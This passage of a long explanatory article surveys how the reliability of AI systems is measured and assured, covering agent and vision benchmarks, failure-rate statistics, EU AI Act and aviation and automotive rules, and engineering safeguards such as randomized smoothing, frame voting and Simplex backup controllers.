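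The comparison with accuracy is somewhat unfair to the newer models. An agent whose chance of success on every task rises from 10 to 50 percent becomes much more useful, yet its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. The same effect raises the consistency scores of small models that reliably fail. Most models were also already close to the maximum score for robustness to tool failures and changed formats, so this part of the score could not rise much.

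The high robustness to tool failures partly reflects a mild test. The software triggered a fault in 20 percent of tool calls, but then allowed up to three attempts to recover, with success probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent. According to the published outline of the code, the share of calls that ended in a fault was therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2 percent. The team acknowledges that its disturbances cover only part of what agents face in practice.

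The models differed more in how they handled rephrased instructions than in how they handled faulty tools. With rephrased instructions, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers attribute the difference to the tasks. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading has a limited effect. An agent that misreads a research question may start searching for something else.

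Agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they have not become much better at telling which of their answers are wrong. If an agent's average confidence is 70 percent and it is right 70 percent of the time, the user still doesn't know which answers to check.

GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, so the team could also check whether agents are less stable on harder tasks. Robustness had no systematic relation to difficulty, but for most models the cost of an attempt varied more between runs on the harder tasks. Outcome consistency rose with difficulty for some models, probably because they failed the hard tasks every time, and fell for others. Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in long reasoning, but they measured a different quantity, variance as a share of the error.

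These experiments correspond to the first two stages of the procedure, but they apply each disturbance at only one strength. They don't show how an agent's behaviour changes as faults become stronger or occur together.

### Agents that operate a computer

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) investigates why agents that work at a desktop computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing give varying results. The tasks came from the OSWorld benchmark. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36 percent in all ten, so its results were inconsistent on about 42 percent of the tasks.

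To measure how much of this comes from the model's own randomness, the team ran three smaller open models with greedy decoding and batch-invariant arithmetic. The pass^3 score rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for Qwen, which can happen when greedy decoding makes a model repeat a bad choice on every run.

Even with these settings, outcomes varied. OpenCUA succeeded in 25.9 percent of single attempts but completed only 18.0 percent of tasks in all three attempts. Since the model should give the same output for the same screen, the remaining variation presumably came from the desktop, for example because a window took slightly longer to load.

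The team then tested three stronger models with cosmetic changes to the screen and with clearer instructions. The table gives pass^3.

| Model | Original task | Cosmetic changes | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

Clearer instructions made the largest difference for GPT-5. The researchers had used the tasks' grading scripts to rewrite the instructions so that they stated what counted as success. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from instructions with several reasonable readings. The agent chose different readings on different runs, but the script accepted only one. A tester who doesn't check for ambiguous instructions will wrongly attribute this variation to the model.

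Agents also varied because they used different plans for the same task. When the team gave them a plan based on their earlier runs and refined it once, GPT-5's pass^3 rose further, from 57.6 to 65.1 percent. Kimi's rose from 38.2 to 42.4 percent, while Claude's fell from 67.3 to 66.2 percent. The plans relied on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded, and an agent in ordinary use would often lack that information.

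To judge such differences, the researchers compared each task with itself. If b tasks become reliable under a new setting and c tasks stop being reliable, McNemar's test uses the statistic

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the setting made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5 percent of the time. With 40 tasks gained and 20 lost, it is 6.7, which is good evidence of an improvement. With 30 gained and 20 lost, it is only 2.0. By this test, the cosmetic changes made Claude less reliable, with a net loss of 20 tasks, but GPT-5's net loss of 10 could be due to chance.

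### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading models consistently answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that have different names, wording or images. The team asked each of 18 models every question six times. The strictest score, family pass^4, requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in all.

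The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8 percent on the strict score. Most of the drop comes from requiring correct answers to all four questions in a family, rather than from run-to-run variation. When the models had to answer the same question correctly four times, they still averaged 95.5 percent. Adding the other three questions in the family lowered the average to 85.8 percent. Even a model that never varied between runs would answer all four questions in a family correctly only 89 percent of the time if it got a random 97 percent of the questions right.

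Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it got right on only some attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, barely varied, scoring 97.8 percent on one attempt and 97.5 percent on four in a row. But its family score was 92.4 percent, because of questions it nearly always got wrong.

A small gap between models on single attempts can become a large one on the strict family score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the family score. Part of this gap came from refusals, which the team counted as failures.

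Failures depended heavily on the exact question. A model that got one question in a family wrong was only slightly more likely to fail the others, which suggests that it did not lack the underlying skill. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions had 11 wrong answers in total. Chance would not make so many models fail the same variant, so repeating only the original question would have missed a systematic weakness.

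About three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, and more reasoning helped little with those. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its strict score from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-based tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual ones.

These scores don't measure reliability in everyday use. The team kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel got it wrong, so the benchmark concentrates on known weak spots. People got 90.8 percent right, but their score isn't comparable because each person answered only the original questions, and only once.

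### How much a flawless test can prove

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

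Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

A camera that takes ten images a second collects three million in 83 hours, but neighbouring images are nearly identical, so they are not independent trials. If the scene changes enough to count as a new trial only every ten seconds, three million trials take more than 8,000 hours of driving. Running one recorded image through a deterministic system three million times counts as a single trial.

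The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If fog was present in 5 percent of the three million trials, only 150,000 of them tested the system in fog. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate in fog is one in 50,000, or twenty times the overall bound. If the test included no fog, it provides no bound for fog. Retraining the model also resets the trial count to zero.

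### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and must "perform consistently" in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup systems are one permitted way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

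This clearly requires robustness but, on a plain reading, not repeatability, because only the level of performance has to stay consistent. A system can maintain 90 percent accuracy every month and still give different answers to the same request. A provider could truthfully declare 90 percent accuracy for any of the three systems compared earlier, although their pass^8 ranges from 43 to 90 percent. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act neither defines consistent performance nor prescribes a way to measure it.

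Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail, but they are late. *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, July 2026), a summary from Luxembourg, counts 18 published European AI standards and 35 in development. The major published standards it lists include one on quality management for the Act, but none on accuracy or robustness. At the international level, it lists a published series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, and a series on testing AI that is still in development. DIN, the German standards body, began its project for a European accuracy standard on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry.

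That was two days after the high-risk duties were originally due to apply. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, as 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU product-safety laws.

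The AI Act leaves most cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. But the Act requires the EU to take Article 15 into account when it writes new AI rules under those laws.

### Aviation

In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to verify the model's stability under normal inputs, a form of repeatability, and its robustness under adverse conditions. Both checks apply to the trained model and again to the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, where the arithmetic may differ. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, a first step towards turning this guidance into formal rules.

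Stability is stricter than repeatability in that it also covers similar inputs, but it permits small differences between runs. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the older standard for flight software, DO-178C, requires deterministic behaviour. A frozen model can meet that requirement on a dedicated computer, but a language model on a shared server generally can't without batch-invariant arithmetic.

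Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours does not apply directly to each individual model output. As with Pai's sign detector, engineers have to show how errors in single images combine to make the aircraft's function fail.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers rely on international standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Rabanser and colleagues describe an earlier edition as covering unknown unsafe scenarios and sensor limitations. The Tempe crash would fit this description, since investigators found no sensor failure and the pause before braking was part of the design.

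Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer looks for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, improves the system or restricts its use, and then tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard in effect requires robustness, and repeatability matters only where a varying output could cause harm. The manufacturer sets and justifies the criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies may require different amounts of testing for similar systems.

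ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles. It calls for a safety argument supported by evidence about the training data, the model and its tests. Manufacturers have to consider robustness, among other properties, but the specification does not require identical outputs or set a general limit on the flip rate. A manufacturer using flip rates as evidence has to choose its own limit and show why it is low enough. For a pedestrian detector, the acceptable limit depends on how many missed images the tracking and braking software can tolerate.

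## What keeps the variation within safe limits?

A pedestrian detector that misses people in some images can still be part of a safe car if other software catches the errors in time. Engineers can train the model so that fewer disturbances change its output, filter the output before the car acts on it, or add sensors and controls that limit the harm from a wrong output. Repeatable arithmetic and action chunking also help, but neither stops sensor noise from changing the model's input.

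### Training with noise

To make a model less sensitive, engineers add noise to its training examples and keep the correct answers unchanged. Training then tends to move the decision boundary away from the examples, so only a larger disturbance changes the model's answer.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, did this with π0, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. For the arm's movements, their program searches for the small change to a recorded action that most increases the model's training error, and then trains on that change. For images and instructions, it tracks how much each kind of disturbance increases the error and trains mostly on the most harmful ones. The team tested the result on LIBERO tasks with 17 kinds of disturbance, and compared it with a version trained on randomly chosen input disturbances. These are some of the success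 rates:

| Disturbance | Original π0 | Random choice of noise | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 93.8% |
| Gaussian noise in the image | 51.4% | 64.1% | 93.8% |
| Gaussian noise in the actions | 31.4% | 30.1% | 36.0% |
| Confusing instructions | 79.2% | 56.7% | 80.2% |
| External force on the arm | 37.1% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6% | 61.8% | 76.6% |

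RobustVLA lost only half a point on undisturbed tasks and ran as fast as the original. Random noise did not help on average, because losses elsewhere offset its gains on damaged images. Noise in the actions remained a serious problem for every version, because these errors can compound.

Most of these gains are against disturbances included in training. The external force is an exception, and Guo and colleagues cite the gain of 3.7 points as evidence that the protection carries over to new faults. This is weak evidence, since a push on the arm has much the same effect as the action noise used in training. When a version was trained only on action noise, its success rate rose from 20.8 to 40.8 percent with dead pixels but fell from 74.6 to 63.2 percent with shifted images. An existing defence that edits distracting details out of the camera image gained 4 points on average against visual faults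 and nothing against the others. LIBERO-RIG likewise found that training on one kind of fault barely helped with the rest, so a manufacturer should count on protection only against the faults used in training.

RobustVLA also worked on a real robot arm with changed lighting, badly calibrated motors and spoken instructions in dialect. After training on 25 demonstrations of one task, π0 succeeded in 37.5 percent of trials with these disturbances and RobustVLA in 92.5 percent. With 100 demonstrations, π0 reached 65 percent, so adding ordinary demonstrations helped less than training with noise.

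### A guarantee from noisy copies

Noise training improves average results but guarantees nothing about a particular image. Randomized smoothing does. The software makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the model on all of them and reports the most common label. If s is the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, no change to the image shorter than

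r = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. With s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius r is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The share that keeps the label falls fastest if the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement. In that case the share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s), which reaches one half when r = s · Φ⁻¹(p). Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate how far an ordinary model is from its nearest error, but for the smoothed model it is a guaranteed minimum.

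Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight version of the guarantee and applied it to ImageNet. For 49 percent of the test images, the label was correct and no change shorter than 0.5 could alter it. A change of that length could alter one colour value of one pixel by half its range, or all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Fog, or shifting the whole image by one pixel, usually changes an image far more.

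The software also has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical. By the rule of three, about 300 copies must all agree before an engineer can be 95 percent confident that p is at least 0.99. A camera that takes ten images a second would therefore need 3,000 model runs a second. Doubling the radius to 1.16 with the same noise would take about 1.8 million agreeing copies per image. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this running time the method's main weakness.

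Stronger noise enlarges the radius with less computation, but it hides details the model needs. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that suggest an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. Smoothing can also make a wrong label very stable.

### What verification can handle

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input within a given range changes the answer. Suppose a pixel value x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the score for "pedestrian" is 3x and the score for "cyclist" is 2x + 0.1. The first score lies between 1.2 and 1.8 and the second between 0.9 and 1.3. These ranges overlap, so the verifier can't yet rule out a change in the answer. It then splits the range of x at 0.5. In the lower half, the pedestrian score is at least 1.2 and the cyclist score is at most 1.1. In the upper half,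 the pedestrian score is at least 1.5 and the cyclist score is at most 1.3. The pedestrian score is higher in both halves, which proves that the answer never changes within the range.

Splitting quickly takes a lot of computation, because halving the ranges of 20 pixels creates over a million cases. The best verifiers need fewer splits because they track how the scores depend on the same inputs. A proof can still take several days, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

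Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition's networks ranged from about 100 to 138 million weights. Some of the problems for the largest network disturb only a single pixel. The vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. They classify only about 60 percent of small images correctly, and the verifier has to cover brightness changes of only one level out of 255. Another set of problems involves camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, whereas the middle level of camera rotation in LIBERO-RIG is 40,000 times as large.

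Verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. When the organizers allowed for rounding differences of up to a millionth, the number rose to five. Some counterexamples broke the required property on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded differently. For 2026, the organizers reran every counterexample with fixed software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the borderline cases repeatable but doesn't show what another machine would compute.

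Verification works best for small networks with few inputs. One standard set of problems uses 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and about 13,000 weights. Other sets use controllers with two to six inputs, and the verifier must cover every state within set limits, not just small changes around examples. Backup controllers can be this small, unlike camera-based pedestrian detectors.

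### Voting over frames

Since most models can't be proved safe, the software that uses their outputs has to tolerate some errors. The simplest way is to require several detections. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 6.7 percent of frames, as in the earlier example with doubled noise, and reports a nonexistent one in 1 percent. Suppose also that the software checks five successive frames and that errors in different frames are independent.

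| Detections required | Pedestrian missed | False alarm | Minimum wait after first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.0001% | 4.9% | None |
| 3 of 5 | 0.27% | 0.001% | 0.2 seconds |
| 5 of 5 | 29% | Almost never | 0.4 seconds |

Requiring a detection in three out of five frames reduces both false detections and missed ones, but it adds a delay. At ten frames a second, the third detection comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 72 km/h travels 4 metres in that time.

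Fog removes most of the gain from voting. Suppose it hides the pedestrian in all five frames in 5 percent of encounters, and the detector misses 1.8 percent of frames in the rest. The average miss rate per frame is still 6.7 percent, but the vote now fails in 5.0 percent of encounters instead of 0.27 percent. If the detector is wrong in more than half of the frames, voting raises the error rate. At an error rate of 60 percent per frame, a three-of-five vote is wrong 68 percent of the time.

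### Two thresholds and one history

Engineers can stop a detection from flickering around a single threshold by setting a higher threshold for switching it on than for switching it off, a method called hysteresis.

Suppose a pedestrian's score averages 0.50 and varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 0.05. With one threshold at 0.50, the detection switches on or off about five times a second. If the detection instead switches on above 0.60 and off below 0.40, the score has to move two standard deviations from its average to cause a switch, and this happens about every 4.4 seconds. With thresholds at 0.65 and 0.35, it happens about every 74 seconds.

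A wider gap makes the software keep its last decision for longer. A pedestrian whose score never rises above 0.60 is never detected, and an object that has gone remains in the output until its score drops below 0.40. With hysteresis, the same image can also produce a detection or none, depending on the images before it. The system is still deterministic, but a tester has to replay the whole sequence to reproduce its output.

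Labels need similar treatment. Tracking software can store an object's positions separately from its label, so changing the label from "vehicle" to "bicycle" affects the prediction of where the object will go but not its measured speed. Uber's software lacked this separation in Tempe. The risk is that the tracker confuses two objects that pass close together and gives one the other's history.

### Different sensors

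A second copy of the same model adds little protection because both copies make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor, which share fewer faults. For instance, a lidar works in the dark, where a camera performs poorly, because it supplies its own light.

Different sensors can still fail for the same reason, as in the earlier fog example, and they also have their own blind spots. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, studies self-driving car crashes. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) describes Waymo cars that hit poles and gates and drove into flooded roads although they had lidar. Lidar can't measure water depth and may miss long, thin objects.

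The software also needs a rule for when the sensors give conflicting readings. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but also brakes for every false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, it has fewer false alarms but misses more obstacles.

### Unfamiliar input and refusal

Another defence is a detector that warns when an input looks unlike the training data. It can measure how far the model's internal numbers are from those that familiar images produce, or compare the answers of several models.

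Such warnings are hard to make useful because unfamiliar inputs are usually rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar frames and 1 percent of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 frames, it flags 95 unfamiliar and 999 familiar ones, so more than 90 percent of its warnings are false. At ten frames a second, a false warning comes about every ten seconds. Requiring several warnings in a row removes many of the false ones but adds the same delay as frame voting.

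Comparing models has limits too. At the disagreement rates D'Amour and colleagues measured, a detector that flagged every disagreement between two copies would miss about half of the unusual images and raise a false alarm on about a quarter of the ordinary ones. It would also miss any error both copies share. The Tesla investigation suggests that a monitor using the same camera as the model has a similar weakness.

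After a warning, the system can refuse to decide. If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs c, answering is the better choice when the probability p of being right satisfies

p ≥ 1 − c

If a refusal does a tenth as much harm as a wrong answer, the system should answer only when it is at least 90 percent likely to be right. A chatbot can decline a question, and a slow robot arm can usually stop. In a car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight, a refusal may be as dangerous as a wrong answer, so something else has to take over.

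### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture supplies that replacement. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a learned model, normally steers. A simpler controller, which engineers can verify, is the backup. A decision module monitors the system's state and the proposed actions, and switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not recover.

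Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. If the backup needs t seconds to respond and then brakes at a constant rate a, it must take over while the gap is still at least

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

At 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds and a = 7 metres per second squared, d is 39 metres. The learned controller is unrestricted while the gap is larger than that. Its output can vary from run to run and its errors can compound, but the car can still stop.

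Engineers can use this design without understanding the learned model, which makes it attractive while proofs about large models aren't feasible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for that reason, alongside testing and verification before deployment. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues tested a version for path-following mobile robots. It kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation, the method whose errors can grow exponentially.

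The guarantee depends on assumptions about the physical world. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 metres per second squared, the required gap is 60 metres, so a backup that takes over at 39 metres would hit the obstacle at about 47 km/h. If engineers always assume a wet road, the backup will often brake unnecessarily on a dry one. Jäger and colleagues address this by recalculating the safe region for the current conditions and choosing among several backup controllers. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers also have to design the rule for switching controllers separately for each system.

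A more basic limit is that the decision module needs an accurate measurement of the gap. If the perception model misses a pedestrian, the road appears clear and the backup never takes over. Simplex therefore protects much better against a bad decision than against a missed object, unless the decision module can detect objects independently of the perception model.

### When a safeguard causes the accident

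Every safeguard so far sometimes acts when it shouldn't or acts too late. If the backup in the dry-road example takes control half a second late, the car is 10 metres closer to the obstacle and hits it at about 43 km/h. An engineer might make the safeguard more sensitive, but then it will brake for obstacles that don't exist, and the driver behind may not react in time.

Cummings attributes half of the self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 to such possible false detections. In these crashes, the self-driving car braked hard and another vehicle hit it from behind. Only about 30 percent of human drivers' crashes are of this type.

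That comparison is weaker than it seems because it uses shares of crashes, not crash rates. If self-driving cars were hit from behind as often per kilometre as human drivers, but had half as many crashes of every other kind, rear-end collisions would make up 46 percent of their total. Some of the braking may also have been justified. In an earlier paper, Cummings put crashes from false detections at only twice the number from missed objects, which would be about 20 percent. The hazard is real, but its size is uncertain. Uber feared it enough to build in the one-second pause that delayed braking in Tempe.

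Jäger and colleagues point out that safety filters, which correct each unsafe action instead of replacing the controller, can cause chattering, a rapid alternation between two actions. A Simplex system can do something similar at the edge of its safe region if the learned controller keeps steering out and the backup keeps steering back in. Hysteresis helps here too, if the backup returns control only once the system is well inside the region.

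Even a timely safe action can be wrong for the situation. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The car braked hard but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Leaving the traffic lane after a collision is normally sensible, but the car had no sensor that could detect a person underneath it.

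### May a learned component carry a safety function?

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings argues that AI which generates text, images or sound should not control or guide any weapon, or any other system whose failure could injure or kill people. She would lift the restriction once researchers can predict when such models will make things up and have a science of testing them, with physical test ranges. She is less strict about AI in general. In her 2026 paper, she rejects an outright ban on AI in weapons, because the same technology runs household devices and aircraft route planners, and calls for rigorous testing instead.

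Parts of her case are outdated or were wrong from the start. Much of her evidence about weak reasoning comes from tests of GPT-4, which is several generations old. She also writes that neural networks give a different output every time they run on the same input, which is not true of a frozen model with repeatable arithmetic.

Cummings's best argument is that designers build safeguards against the failures they expect, and they did not expect most of the crashes in her data. False detections accounted for 50 percent of the crashes and unexpected actions by other road users for 33 percent. According to Cummings, both problems emerged only once the cars were on real roads. She doesn't trust human supervisors to catch the failures that safeguards miss, because weapons act too fast for them, and people who face many false reports under time pressure tend to accept whatever the machine recommends.

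Christian Agrell directs the AI research programme at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. In Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failure", 2026), he argues that engineers have always allowed for failures by people and machine parts, and have built barriers that keep one fault from becoming an accident. If an autonomous ship misreads its surroundings and picks a dangerous course, an independent monitor, a fixed limit, a human or an automatic mechanism can intervene. Designers of autonomous ships already use such principles, and the ships must be able to reach a safe state when an important function fails.

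This partly answers Cummings, because a barrier can work even when its designers didn't anticipate the cause of an error. A speed limit in a harbour works whether glare, fog or a rare kind of boat caused the model's error. But a barrier works only against the outcomes it was designed to prevent, and the Cruise car's designers had not provided for a person under the car.

Agrell also argues that if Norwegian industry waits, it could fall behind competitors that use AI to work more efficiently. Cummings acknowledges that developers can't find every failure in simulation and need real-world experience. She replies that with self-driving cars, the public has borne the risk of that learning, and that test ranges would provide much of the experience under controlled conditions. Agrell accepts that badly implemented AI can cause serious accidents, and wants risk analysis to determine where to move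 fast and where to hold back.

Agrell and Cummings agree more than their conclusions suggest. In Agrell's ship, as in a Simplex system, much of the safety comes from the barriers rather than the learned model. This approach needs a barrier that doesn't depend on the model and can act in time. A slow ship in open water may have minutes to respond and a safe state to fall back on, but a weapon may have neither, which supports Cummings's restriction for weapons.

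Cars are the hardest case, because avoiding pedestrians requires perception and nobody has written a simple rule that recognizes a pedestrian in a camera image. A written rule can trigger the brakes when lidar detects something solid ahead, without identifying the object. It would still miss some thin poles and misjudge a flooded road. In those cases the car depends on its learned components, and the manufacturer has to show by testing that these components fail rarely enough.
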